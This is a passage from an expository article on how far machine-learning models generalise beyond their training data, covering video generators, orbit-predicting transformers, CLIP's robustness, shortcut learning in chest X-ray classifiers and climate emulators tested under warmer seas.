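A single wave looks nothing like the random fields used in training, so the network can't have succeeded by copying a similar example. But every random field is a sum of many compressing waves, so the training data did contain the interactions between such waves, always mixed with thousands of others. The network learned a rule that still worked when only one or two waves were present. It failed on sideways waves, but no training field contained one, so any treatment of them would have fitted the data equally well.

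The network's rule covers only one of the two kinds of wave that Newton's law of gravity covers, so it is more general than a collection of examples but less general than the law. Jamieson and colleagues expected the failure for this reason. The network's design may also have contributed, since a network that adds its output to the input has to cancel part of the input to stop a wave from growing. The failure does no harm in ordinary use, because sideways waves die away early in the universe's history and simulations normally leave them out.

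### Rolling and colliding balls on video

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the slow-ball test, among many others, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and had to produce the rest. A program then measured the balls' velocities in the generated video.

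Within the training range, the results were nearly perfect. For the rolling ball, a large generator trained on three million videos had a velocity error of 0.012, compared with the measuring program's error of 0.010 on correct videos. Outside the range of training speeds and sizes, the same generator's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error. For a medium-sized generator, it was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

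Generators handled new combinations of objects better when they had trained on more combinations. Each scene in this test contained a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, such as jars, bars and other balls, which makes 70 possible selections. The researchers kept ten selections for testing. A generator trained on six of the other selections produced physically implausible videos in 67% of the test cases. Training on 30 selections reduced this to 18%, and training on 60 reduced it to 10%.

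Even the six selections included every pair of object types, so new pairs don't explain the improvement. Kang and colleagues credit the greater variety of combinations. But the number of videos also grew tenfold, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. People judged these videos by whether the motion looked plausible, which is a more lenient standard than a measured velocity.

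The evidence of copying comes from smaller experiments. A generator trained on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 tended to speed up slower balls. When the training data also included mirror images, in which balls roll to the left, some slow balls that started towards the right suddenly reversed. The researchers suggest that the mirrored videos were the closest match for a slow ball. But a ball rolling right at 1.5 is closer in speed and direction to one rolling right at 2.5 than to any ball rolling left. The generator was apparently imitating its training cases, but matching them by something other than speed and direction alone.

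Another experiment showed that the generator relied more on colour than on shape, size or speed. After training on red balls and blue squares, it turned a blue ball into a square and a red square into a ball in all 1,400 tests. No object in the training data changed shape, so the rule that objects keep their shape would have fitted the data just as well.

The generator did not always copy its training cases. For collisions, the researchers removed square patches from the range of starting speeds in the training data. The generator did nearly as well inside these gaps as on familiar speeds, and made large errors only beyond the outer edge of the range. With only two speeds to consider, the convex hull of the training data was a useful boundary. For the rolling ball, the generator filled small gaps in speed correctly, but in a wide gap it shifted the ball's speed towards the slow or fast training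 speeds.

### What later generators do

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that image generators also extrapolate slightly beyond their training data. They put an object in the right place in 97.4% of tests at positions between those in the training data. The share fell to 49% at 4.6 pixels beyond the training positions and to 11% at 5.8 pixels. When asked for a size outside the training range, they produced one closer to the request than the nearest training size was in all but one case. They therefore did more than copy, but not enough to count as having learned the rule.

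In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether three publicly available video generators follow a physical setting named in the prompt. They prompted for videos of an object falling under different strengths of gravity, then measured its acceleration. The measured values matched the true ones almost exactly in simulated videos with correct physics, but had no detectable relation to the gravity requested in the generated videos.

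The acceleration depended on the random seed, which sets the generator's starting noise, rather than on the value requested. With one seed, the generator CogVideoX produced an acceleration of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15. With another seed, it was about 7.1. This pattern fits neither copying the nearest familiar value nor falling back on a single default such as Earth's gravity. The object in these clips fell with a steady acceleration, which is the right form of motion, but the value of that acceleration was wrong.

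The evidence for this result is limited. The test used older generators and simple drawn scenes unlike the videos they had trained on. In 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and physical setting, no clip contained motion that the researchers could measure. The test also depends on the link between a prompt's wording and the motion, which a generator could fail to learn even if it had learned mechanics.

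Some later models extend their rules to larger problems. *ViDecide* (2026) describes models that solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, the training puzzles had up to three boxes and the test puzzles had four or five. In a second game, the training boards were at most 8 × 8 squares and the test boards were 9 × 9. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame after another solved 32–51%, and extra training raised this to 38–74%. The paper concludes that the models learned transferable rules. The larger puzzles use the same moves as the smaller ones, so the results test new combinations of familiar parts, not unfamiliar physical values.

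How a model represents a scene also matters. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) presents a simulator that represents objects as collections of small three-dimensional blobs. When the researchers removed the ground, which had been present throughout training, its simulations remained physically consistent. A conventional video model adapted to the same data often left the objects hanging in the air. It seems to have learned the height at which objects stopped falling in the training videos, but not that the ground stopped them. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) likewise suggests that video models which predict the effects of actions still rely heavily on how scenes look. Their accuracy fell most in unfamiliar scenes with cloth, particles or complicated robot arms.

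### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based their test on the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

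They then trained the network further, on a small amount of data, to output the gravitational force on each planet. The reasoning was that a network that already used Newton's law would need few examples to learn this new task. But its force predictions for our own solar system were poor. In a larger version of the test, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to match the network's outputs. Newton's law says that

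$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance plays no part. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found the correct law every time. They concluded that the network relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

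The comparison is partly unfair, because the network received only positions, while the comparison model received the masses directly. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so the network could hardly work out the size of the force for a new planet. The missing masses don't explain errors in direction, because the force always points towards the star. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compared predicted and true directions in a similar experiment. With standard training, the average cosine between them was 0.337, equivalent to an angle of about 70°. Using positions relative to the star, together with a training task that emphasised change over time, raised the cosine to 0.544, or about 57°.

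Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then adapted them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned only as much about the board as the original task required, and a model may likewise be able to predict an orbit without learning the force that produces it.

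### Kepler's rule and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what the orbit network had learned instead. They first found a problem with its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more related than two distant ones. Coding chemical elements as on-off switches has the same drawback. Even after training, the network's internal description of position was rough, and a circular orbit appeared in it as four blurred clusters.

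Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network received. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_t\rVert^3}$$

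Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. A network given a hundred earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it.

To find out which method a network used, the researchers used linear probes to look for physical quantities in its internal numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to match a known quantity.

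| Earlier positions supplied | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, which they attribute to its greater tolerance of noise.

Fitting an ellipse also counts as a rule by the slow-ball test, because it applies to orbits unlike any in the training data. So a network that fails to find Newton's law may still have learned a rule rather than copied cases. But Newton's law applies more widely. When a second star passes close to the planet, the path is no longer an ellipse, but the law still holds once we add the second star's pull. Liu makes a similar point about chaotic motion in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* and recommends more varied training tasks to separate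 rules that work equally well on simple orbits.

The Newtonian network's range is also uncertain. Every star in its training data had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in the original experiment, two positions would not be enough to predict the third, because the same two would be followed by a different third around a heavier star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better in radically new conditions.

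### Evidence from inside the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, give another explanation for the poor force predictions. They argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before any extra training. Across 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the correlation between the probe's output and the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the network with extra training. A probe applied directly to the input positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to extract.

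The extra training data may have caused the damage. Every star in those data had the same mass, whereas masses had varied widely in the original training. After the extra training, planets' speeds and distances were harder to read from the network's internal numbers, but mass was as easy to read as before.

Extra training can also mislead in the opposite direction, by adding the knowledge it is meant to detect. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted supernova explosions badly. The probe found almost no trace of the gas's energy in them, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best. After extra training on the energy, the correlation rose to 0.71, so most of that knowledge must have come from the new examples.

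However, their evidence that the networks had learned physical laws is weaker than these correlations suggest. For one simulated gas, they recovered the formula $E \approx 1.48\,P$ for the energy per unit volume, where $P$ is the pressure and the correct factor is 1.5. But pressure was among the network's inputs, so the network may only have preserved it. For orbits, they recovered a formula with a $1/r^2$ term plus a complicated remainder, whereas the true law is a product.

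A correlation of 0.91 is also compatible with Kepler's rule. Liu and colleagues could read the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 even from the network that they classed as Keplerian. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that the internal frequencies of another model trained on orbits followed Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and its period, with an exponent of −1.4991, where the exact value is −1.5. The match is close, but any network that predicts many orbits accurately has to reproduce their periods, whether or not it computes a force.

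*LAWFUL* (2026) argues that accurate predictions can't establish whether a network has learned a law, and that researchers have to analyse its internal workings. Such analysis could be especially useful where nobody can run a test that would distinguish a learned law from a set of learned cases. But a probe shows only that a quantity is available inside the network, not that the network uses it.

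Steering is a more direct method, in which researchers change an internal quantity and check whether the prediction changes as the law requires. In the orbit network, they could increase the internal value for the force by 10% and see whether the planet's next position shifts towards the star by 10% of the last term in the equation above. If it did so for many orbits, that would be good evidence that the network computes the motion from the force. The probes in both orbit studies only read the internal numbers.

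## Classifiers under unfamiliar conditions

Shirley Ho's elephant comparison in the Simons Foundation announcement, taken literally, would require a classifier trained to label only cats and dogs to recognise an elephant, which it cannot do. Such a classifier computes a score for "cat" and a score for "dog" and converts them to probabilities that add up to 1. A photograph of an elephant might get 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat". The classifier has no output for "elephant", so it can't give that label however well it has learned to detect visual features.

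The cosmology network did not have this problem, because it outputs a displacement for each particle, and displacements can also describe a universe with more matter. A closer counterpart to it would be a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to label drawings of them. The possible answers stay the same and only the inputs change. Most research on classifiers in unfamiliar conditions is about changes like this.

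### Naming a class without labelled examples

Some classifiers can label an image "elephant" without having been given a labelled set of elephants. This is called zero-shot classification, and the best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns text into a list of the same length. Each training step uses 32,768 images with their captions, and adjusts both networks so that each image's list points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's list and in a different direction from the other captions' lists.

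To classify an image, the user writes a description of each possible answer, such as "A photo of an elephant". If $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and description $k$ (the cosine of the angle between their lists), the probability of answer $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{c\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{c\,s_j}}$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor of at most 100, which is also learned in training. Suppose that $c$ is 100 and that an elephant photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with the elephant description, 0.22 with the cat description and 0.20 with the dog description. The answer is then "elephant" with a probability above 99.9%. If the user supplies only the cat and dog descriptions, the answer for the same photograph is "cat" with a probability of 88%. CLIP is still limited to a list of answers, but the user can extend the list without any more training.

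This works only if CLIP has already learned how elephants look and what people call them. Its training set had 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To collect them, Radford and colleagues searched for 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. "Elephant" is surely one of these, so CLIP had almost certainly trained on many captioned pictures of elephants. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP had no labelled examples from the test dataset, but it could already be familiar with the kinds of object in it.

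On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, CLIP was right 76.2% of the time without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. That matched a well-known network trained on all of them. CLIP's accuracy depended on how the classes were described. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and for the birds, and the single word "crane" doesn't distinguish them. Using better descriptions, and averaging across 80 of them, raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

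CLIP also identified the breeds of cats and dogs in photographs with 93.5% accuracy. People who had seen no examples of the 37 breeds managed 54%, and one example of each breed raised this to 76%. Prior exposure probably explains much of the difference, since captions on the internet often name the breed and few people know all 37.

CLIP was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images, finding tumours in lymph nodes and judging the distance to the nearest car, perhaps partly because captions seldom contain this kind of information. The new chemical elements in the materials tests posed a similar problem, because a description of something new helps only if training has already linked it to the right features.

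### Accuracy on the line

For changes that keep the same set of possible answers, the best-known finding is that accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour matching to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new samples from its training distribution against its accuracy on images from a changed distribution.

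One of the changed test sets was ImageNet-V2, which other researchers had collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. For 219 models, the points lay almost exactly on a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, put the usual loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 at 12 percentage points. But a model that did better on the original images almost always did better on the new ones. In detailed tests on other image collections, changing a model's settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved the model along the line but not off it.

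Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Picture the two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The new conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and also push them in a random direction. A linear classifier that was trained without any information about this direction then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

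where $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $a$ of the area to its left. (The plots also use this scale.) If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with an accuracy of 95% drops to about 87.5%, and one with 75% drops to about 68%.

The random push has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one direction that affects the classifier's output. The error in the formula shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the push is instead along a feature that some models use more than others, there is no reason to expect a linear relationship.

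The experiments had exceptions too. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of some small images, $R^2$ fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. In the most worrying exception, models that were equally accurate on familiar data got very different results on tissue samples from a new hospital.

### Three explanations for CLIP

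CLIP models lie well above the line for models trained on ImageNet. Researchers measure this advantage as "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on changed images minus the accuracy the line predicts. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 12 for models trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues averaged over seven changed test sets, including sketches and unusual views of objects, and found that CLIP reduced the accuracy gap between familiar and changed images by up to 75%.

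The main possible explanations for the advantage are training on captions, the variety of the training images, and training images that closely resemble the test images.

Fang and colleagues tested the first by recovering the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained some networks on the photographs and captions using CLIP's method, and others on the same photographs with the ordinary class labels. The caption-trained networks stayed roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line. They also trained a network without a language model on a more varied collection of 15 million images, and it did about as well as CLIP-style training on that collection. They concluded that captions help only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

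This leaves open which property of the data helps. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection often used to train CLIP models. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the collection and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

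The researchers then removed the 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did, and retrained the model on the remaining 193 million or so. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet line predicts about 14% for a model of this quality, so close matches explain only a small part of the advantage.

However, this left millions of other drawings in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) instead removed drawings and similar images of every kind. They labelled 19,000 images by hand as photographs, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or unclear cases, and used most of them to train a program that sorted the rest of the training set. This left 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. The table compares CLIP models trained on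 three sets of equal size.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 57 million images chosen at random | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was little more than half as high, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The second row matters because the random set also contained many unclear cases, such as collages, which might have explained the difference. Replacing some photographs with clear renditions restored the accuracy. The relative loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs does not seem to make up for missing renditions.

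The two results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. A CLIP model needs examples of the sketch style, but not a near-copy of the test sketch. After the first removal, the training set had few close matches for a given sketch of a dog, but it still had photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals. Combining the two would be compositional generalisation, which the 2023 paper raises as an open question. The model also learned something about drawings from photographs alone, since 22% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes.

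The variety of CLIP's training data is the best-supported explanation for its robustness advantage, as long as that variety includes the styles in the test. Most test sets of drawings resembled images in CLIP's training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also suggests that overlap with the training data may explain part of the advantage, and reports that CLIP is not robust to artificial distortions of images.

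### Shortcuts and underspecification

Many classifier failures come from shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but has no reliable connection to it. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of training pictures in which cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand. A network trained on them may classify any animal on grass as a cow.

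Suppose that a simple classifier adds up two clues:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{shape} + w_2 \times \text{background}$$

Each clue is +1 if it points to a cow and −1 if it points to a camel, and a positive score means "cow". If every cow in the data is on grass and every camel is on sand, the two clues always agree. A classifier with weights of 0.8 for the animal and 0.2 for the ground then gives exactly the same scores as one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and both are right every time on this data. For a cow on sand, the first classifier scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and outputs "cow", while the second scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and outputs "camel".

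Underspecification occurs when many models fit the training and test data equally well but differ elsewhere. The term became widely known through D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They compared models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. The models performed equally well on ordinary tests but differently under stress tests, which deliberately change one aspect of the conditions. A user therefore can't choose between these models by their ordinary test scores.

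With underspecification, the ordinary test doesn't show which model to choose, but in other cases it favours the model that does worse on unfamiliar images. Suppose that an animal's shape is a reliable clue in only 85% of familiar photographs, because some are blurred, while the background is right in 90%. A classifier that uses the background will then beat one that uses the shape. If the background is right in only 30% of photographs from a new region, while the shape is still right in 85%, the classifier that uses the shape will do better there.

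### A new hospital

Both problems occur with medical images. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for breast cancer in tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a hospital absent from the training data. With two possible answers, 50% is no better than guessing. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably but didn't remove it. The spread also remained after averaging each kind of model over ten training runs, so random seeds can't be the whole cause.

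More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed anything abnormal, and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one followed the usual line, with a correlation of 0.86. But for a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better on the familiar collections tended to do worse on these images, which the overall correlation did not show.

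The researchers found this subset with a search program that picks images to minimise the correlation, so a negative value is partly expected. But they guarded against chance by using some models for the search and others for the final check. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero. The program doesn't always find a large subset. In a collection of drawings and photographs, it found only 250 suitable images, or 6%.

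It is less clear what the 55,000 X-rays have in common. One group of conditions of the lining around the lungs was somewhat more common among them (68%, against 61% overall), but the difference is too small to define a group that a doctor could recognise. The cause is also uncertain. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article on the study, gives the example of a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays and that happens to coincide with a certain disease. A model that relies on the marking could miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use it. This is an illustration, not a finding from the study's images. In the article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 is a weaker result than that, because it describes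 a tendency across many models and not the rank of the best one.

Wrong labels can also make accuracy under new conditions fall as accuracy under familiar conditions rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the type of object. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, the accuracies moved in opposite directions. This happened because a network has to use irrelevant details to fit a wrong label, and those details change under new conditions. Stopping training earlier preserved a weaker positive relation. In a simpler simulation, adding training data reduced accuracy under new conditions because it also added wrong labels.

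Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line is common because most benchmarks don't change the misleading clues in a way that harms accuracy. Photographing more cows on grass would never expose a classifier that relies on grass. They recommend building tests around events that change such clues naturally, such as a pandemic. This agrees with the simple two-cloud model, in which the line depends on the push being in a direction unrelated to what the models use. A straight line for one kind of change is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

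### What carries over to simulators

Average scores can mislead for simulators much as they do for classifiers, and they did for the weather networks trained without strong cyclones. In the removal experiments in both fields, deleting only the closest examples did much less harm than deleting every example of a kind, whether drawings in one style or strong tropical cyclones. A model that seems to extrapolate, in either field, may have trained on similar examples elsewhere in its data.

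Simulators can also learn shortcuts, as the video model that left objects hanging in the air apparently did. In its training data, height was as hard to separate from contact with the ground as cows were from grass.

Classifiers differ from simulators mainly because the patterns they learn may not hold in new conditions. Gravity works the same way in every universe that the cosmology network was tested on, but a marking on an X-ray can go with a disease at one hospital and not at the next. Doctors at two hospitals may also disagree about what counts as abnormal, so the same X-ray can get different labels.

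This difference is smaller than it first appears. Sanyal and colleagues describe a widely held assumption that a change of conditions doesn't affect how the label depends on the relevant features. A cow, for example, has the same shape on sand as on grass. But a classifier receives pixels and has to work out which features are relevant, while a particle simulator receives positions and velocities, which people chose because the laws of motion depend on them. As with the tank on the Moon, fixed laws guarantee a fixed rule only if the input contains everything that affects the outcome. A climate network that receives averages over large grid cells doesn't receive information about the small clouds inside them, so the relation between its inputs and rainfall can change even though the physics doesn't.

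Wrong labels are mostly not a problem when the training data come from a reference simulation, because the simulation's errors are systematic and it doesn't assign random answers to half of the cases. But errors build up over a rollout, so a long simulation could still become inaccurate even if single-step accuracy under unfamiliar conditions were a perfect linear function of accuracy under familiar ones.

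People who build a simulator can also break misleading correlations in its training data. If deep tanks in the data are always gently shaken, they can run the reference simulation with deep tanks and hard shaking. A hospital usually can't do the same, because it can't produce new cases that have the disease but not the marking. Weather models trained on past records are closer to the hospital's position, unless someone uses a physical model to simulate storms missing from those records.

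## Credible output and correct output in climate emulators

Many climate emulators learn from records of past weather, and people want to use them to project future conditions that those records don't contain. An emulator's output is credible if it looks physically reasonable to an expert or passes routine checks. It is correct if it matches, closely enough for its purpose, what the real climate would do or what the reference simulation computes. A weather forecaster finds out within days whether a credible forecast was correct, but nobody can compare a projection for 2100 with the real climate in time to use it.

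Looking at the maps doesn't help much, because the quantity that matters in a projection is usually small compared with everything else on the map. This quantity is the forced response, the difference that a change in forcing makes to the climate:

$$R = \text{climate}(\text{new forcing}) - \text{climate}(\text{old forcing})$$

Average temperatures differ by tens of degrees between the tropics and the poles, but the land has warmed by only about one degree in recent decades. An emulator that ignored the forcing could still produce warm tropics, cold poles and realistic storms, even though its $R$ would be zero.

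### The right trend for the wrong reason

An emulator can reproduce the observed warming and still have the wrong forced response. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compares emulators of the global atmosphere with the ERA5 record for 1981–2014, when the land warmed by 0.96 kelvin (K), or 0.96 °C. The emulators take observed sea temperatures and sea ice as input and compute the weather above them.

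This trend is hard to match even though it is in the training data. Averaged over 34 years of six-hour steps, the warming is about 0.00002 K per step. The training error covers periods of hours to months, so it barely changes if the network gets the trend wrong.

ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, does reproduce the land warming. Its inputs also include the carbon dioxide level. Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with the observed carbon dioxide and 37 times with a constant level. With the constant level, the land warming disappeared, even though the seas warmed exactly as in the other runs. In physical models, land warming fell only from 0.90 to 0.60 K when researchers held carbon dioxide and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels, because warmer seas also warm the land.

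The record alone can't separate the two causes. Suppose the seas warm by 0.6 K and the land by 0.9 K while carbon dioxide rises by 60 parts per million. One emulator computes land warming as 1.5 times sea warming, and another as 0.015 K per part per million of carbon dioxide. Both fit the record exactly. If the seas then warm by 4 K at constant carbon dioxide, the first predicts 6 K of land warming and the second none. This is underspecification, as with the classifiers that could use either the cow or the grass.

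ACE2 did agree with the physical models on a pattern of summer winds over Europe, where about the same share of the trend remained without rising carbon dioxide. But the emulators and the physical models all made this pattern too weak, even though the emulators' training data contained the full pattern.

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which supplied most of the emulators in this comparison, doesn't allow carbon dioxide as an input. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network can use the gas's steadily rising concentration as a clock and learn the dates of particular events, such as major El Niños. But removing the input did not lead ACE2's successor, ACE2.1, to learn the effect of the seas instead, and the model produced very little land warming. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) points out that sea temperature carries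 a weaker version of the same risk, and proposes a variant of ACE2 trained with variable masking, which hides some of the inputs.

An emulator that isn't given carbon dioxide can also produce the correct trend without its physical cause. Most of the AIMIP emulators reproduced the observed cooling of the lower stratosphere. In physical models, this cooling results from changes in carbon dioxide and ozone, but the emulators received neither as input. They had probably learned to associate the cooling with ocean warming over the same period.

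The clearest case of memorised output came from cBottle, a generative emulator from NVIDIA. High above the equator, the wind alternates between easterly and westerly in a cycle of a little over two years. For 1980–2014, the training period, cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the record, and an expert who saw only those years would have found the cycle entirely credible. For 2015–2024, the correlation was −0.1. The cycle arises within the atmosphere, not from the seas, and cBottle can't carry it forward in time because it generates each moment separately. Baxter and colleagues infer that cBottle retrieved the winds of the training period by matching the pattern of sea temperatures.

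### Seas four degrees warmer

Henn and colleagues also tested the AIMIP emulators outside the historical record. Six groups submitted eight emulators, nearly all trained only on 1979–2014. For the historical climate, most had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model. The groups then raised the temperature of all the seas by 2 K and by 4 K. Nobody knows exactly how the climate would respond, but physical models consistently predict that the air would warm about as much as the seas, and more over land.

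The difficulty arises partly because the sea temperature map has no values over land, so each group had to decide what to supply there.

| Emulator | Sea temperatures supplied over land | Air temperature with warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | None (the network uses learned land values) | Close to the physical model, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Interpolated between the seas on either side, and warmed with them | Close to the physical model, with extra warming over land |
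| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | A constant, not warmed | General warming, with no extra over land |
| cBottle and MD-1.5 | A constant, not warmed | Too little warming over the seas, and cooling over land |
| ACE2.1 | None (the network predicts the land temperature) | Too little warming over the seas, and cooling over land |

Cooling over land is implausible when all the seas are warmer. Using a constant input value over land may contribute to it, since the network then receives warm seas next to unchanged land. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as the architecture, must also matter, because ArchesWeather used a constant value and predicted warmer land, while ACE2.1 predicted cooler land without one.

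NeuralGCM, from Google, combines a conventional solver for the large-scale winds with a network for smaller processes. Baxter and colleagues think the solver carries warmth from the seas to the land, which would be a useful inductive bias. The success of DLESyM, which has no such solver, is harder to interpret because its input over land was warmed along with the seas and so already contained part of the answer.

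The emulators that cooled the land in this test, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5, were already between 0.85 and 1.1 K too cold over land in 2015–2024, after the end of their training data. cBottle still reproduced the year-to-year variation well (a correlation of 0.87), so a chart of its temperature anomalies could look convincing even though its absolute temperatures were too low.

*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) also reports cold errors over northern land in winter. Forecasts for 2020–2025 by two weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, as did ACE2's output for 1996–2010. ACE2's error looks more like a pull towards the average of its training data, most of which came from before 1996, than simply a failure to go beyond the training years. Its training data also included 2011–2019, so the test years fell between training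 years.

According to Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, most earlier tests in other climates also found some loss of accuracy. Their list includes the original tests of ACE2 and NeuralGCM, and the study of weather models by Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*.

ACE2's developers have worked on the problem by connecting the emulator to a slab ocean, a simple layer of water that stores heat, so that sea temperatures can respond to carbon dioxide. More recently, they trained on physical simulations instead of the historical record, and varied carbon dioxide independently of the date. Baxter and colleagues report that this gave a more physically realistic split of surface warming between the effects of sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. This method isn't available for an emulator trained only on the historical record, in which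 sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rise together.

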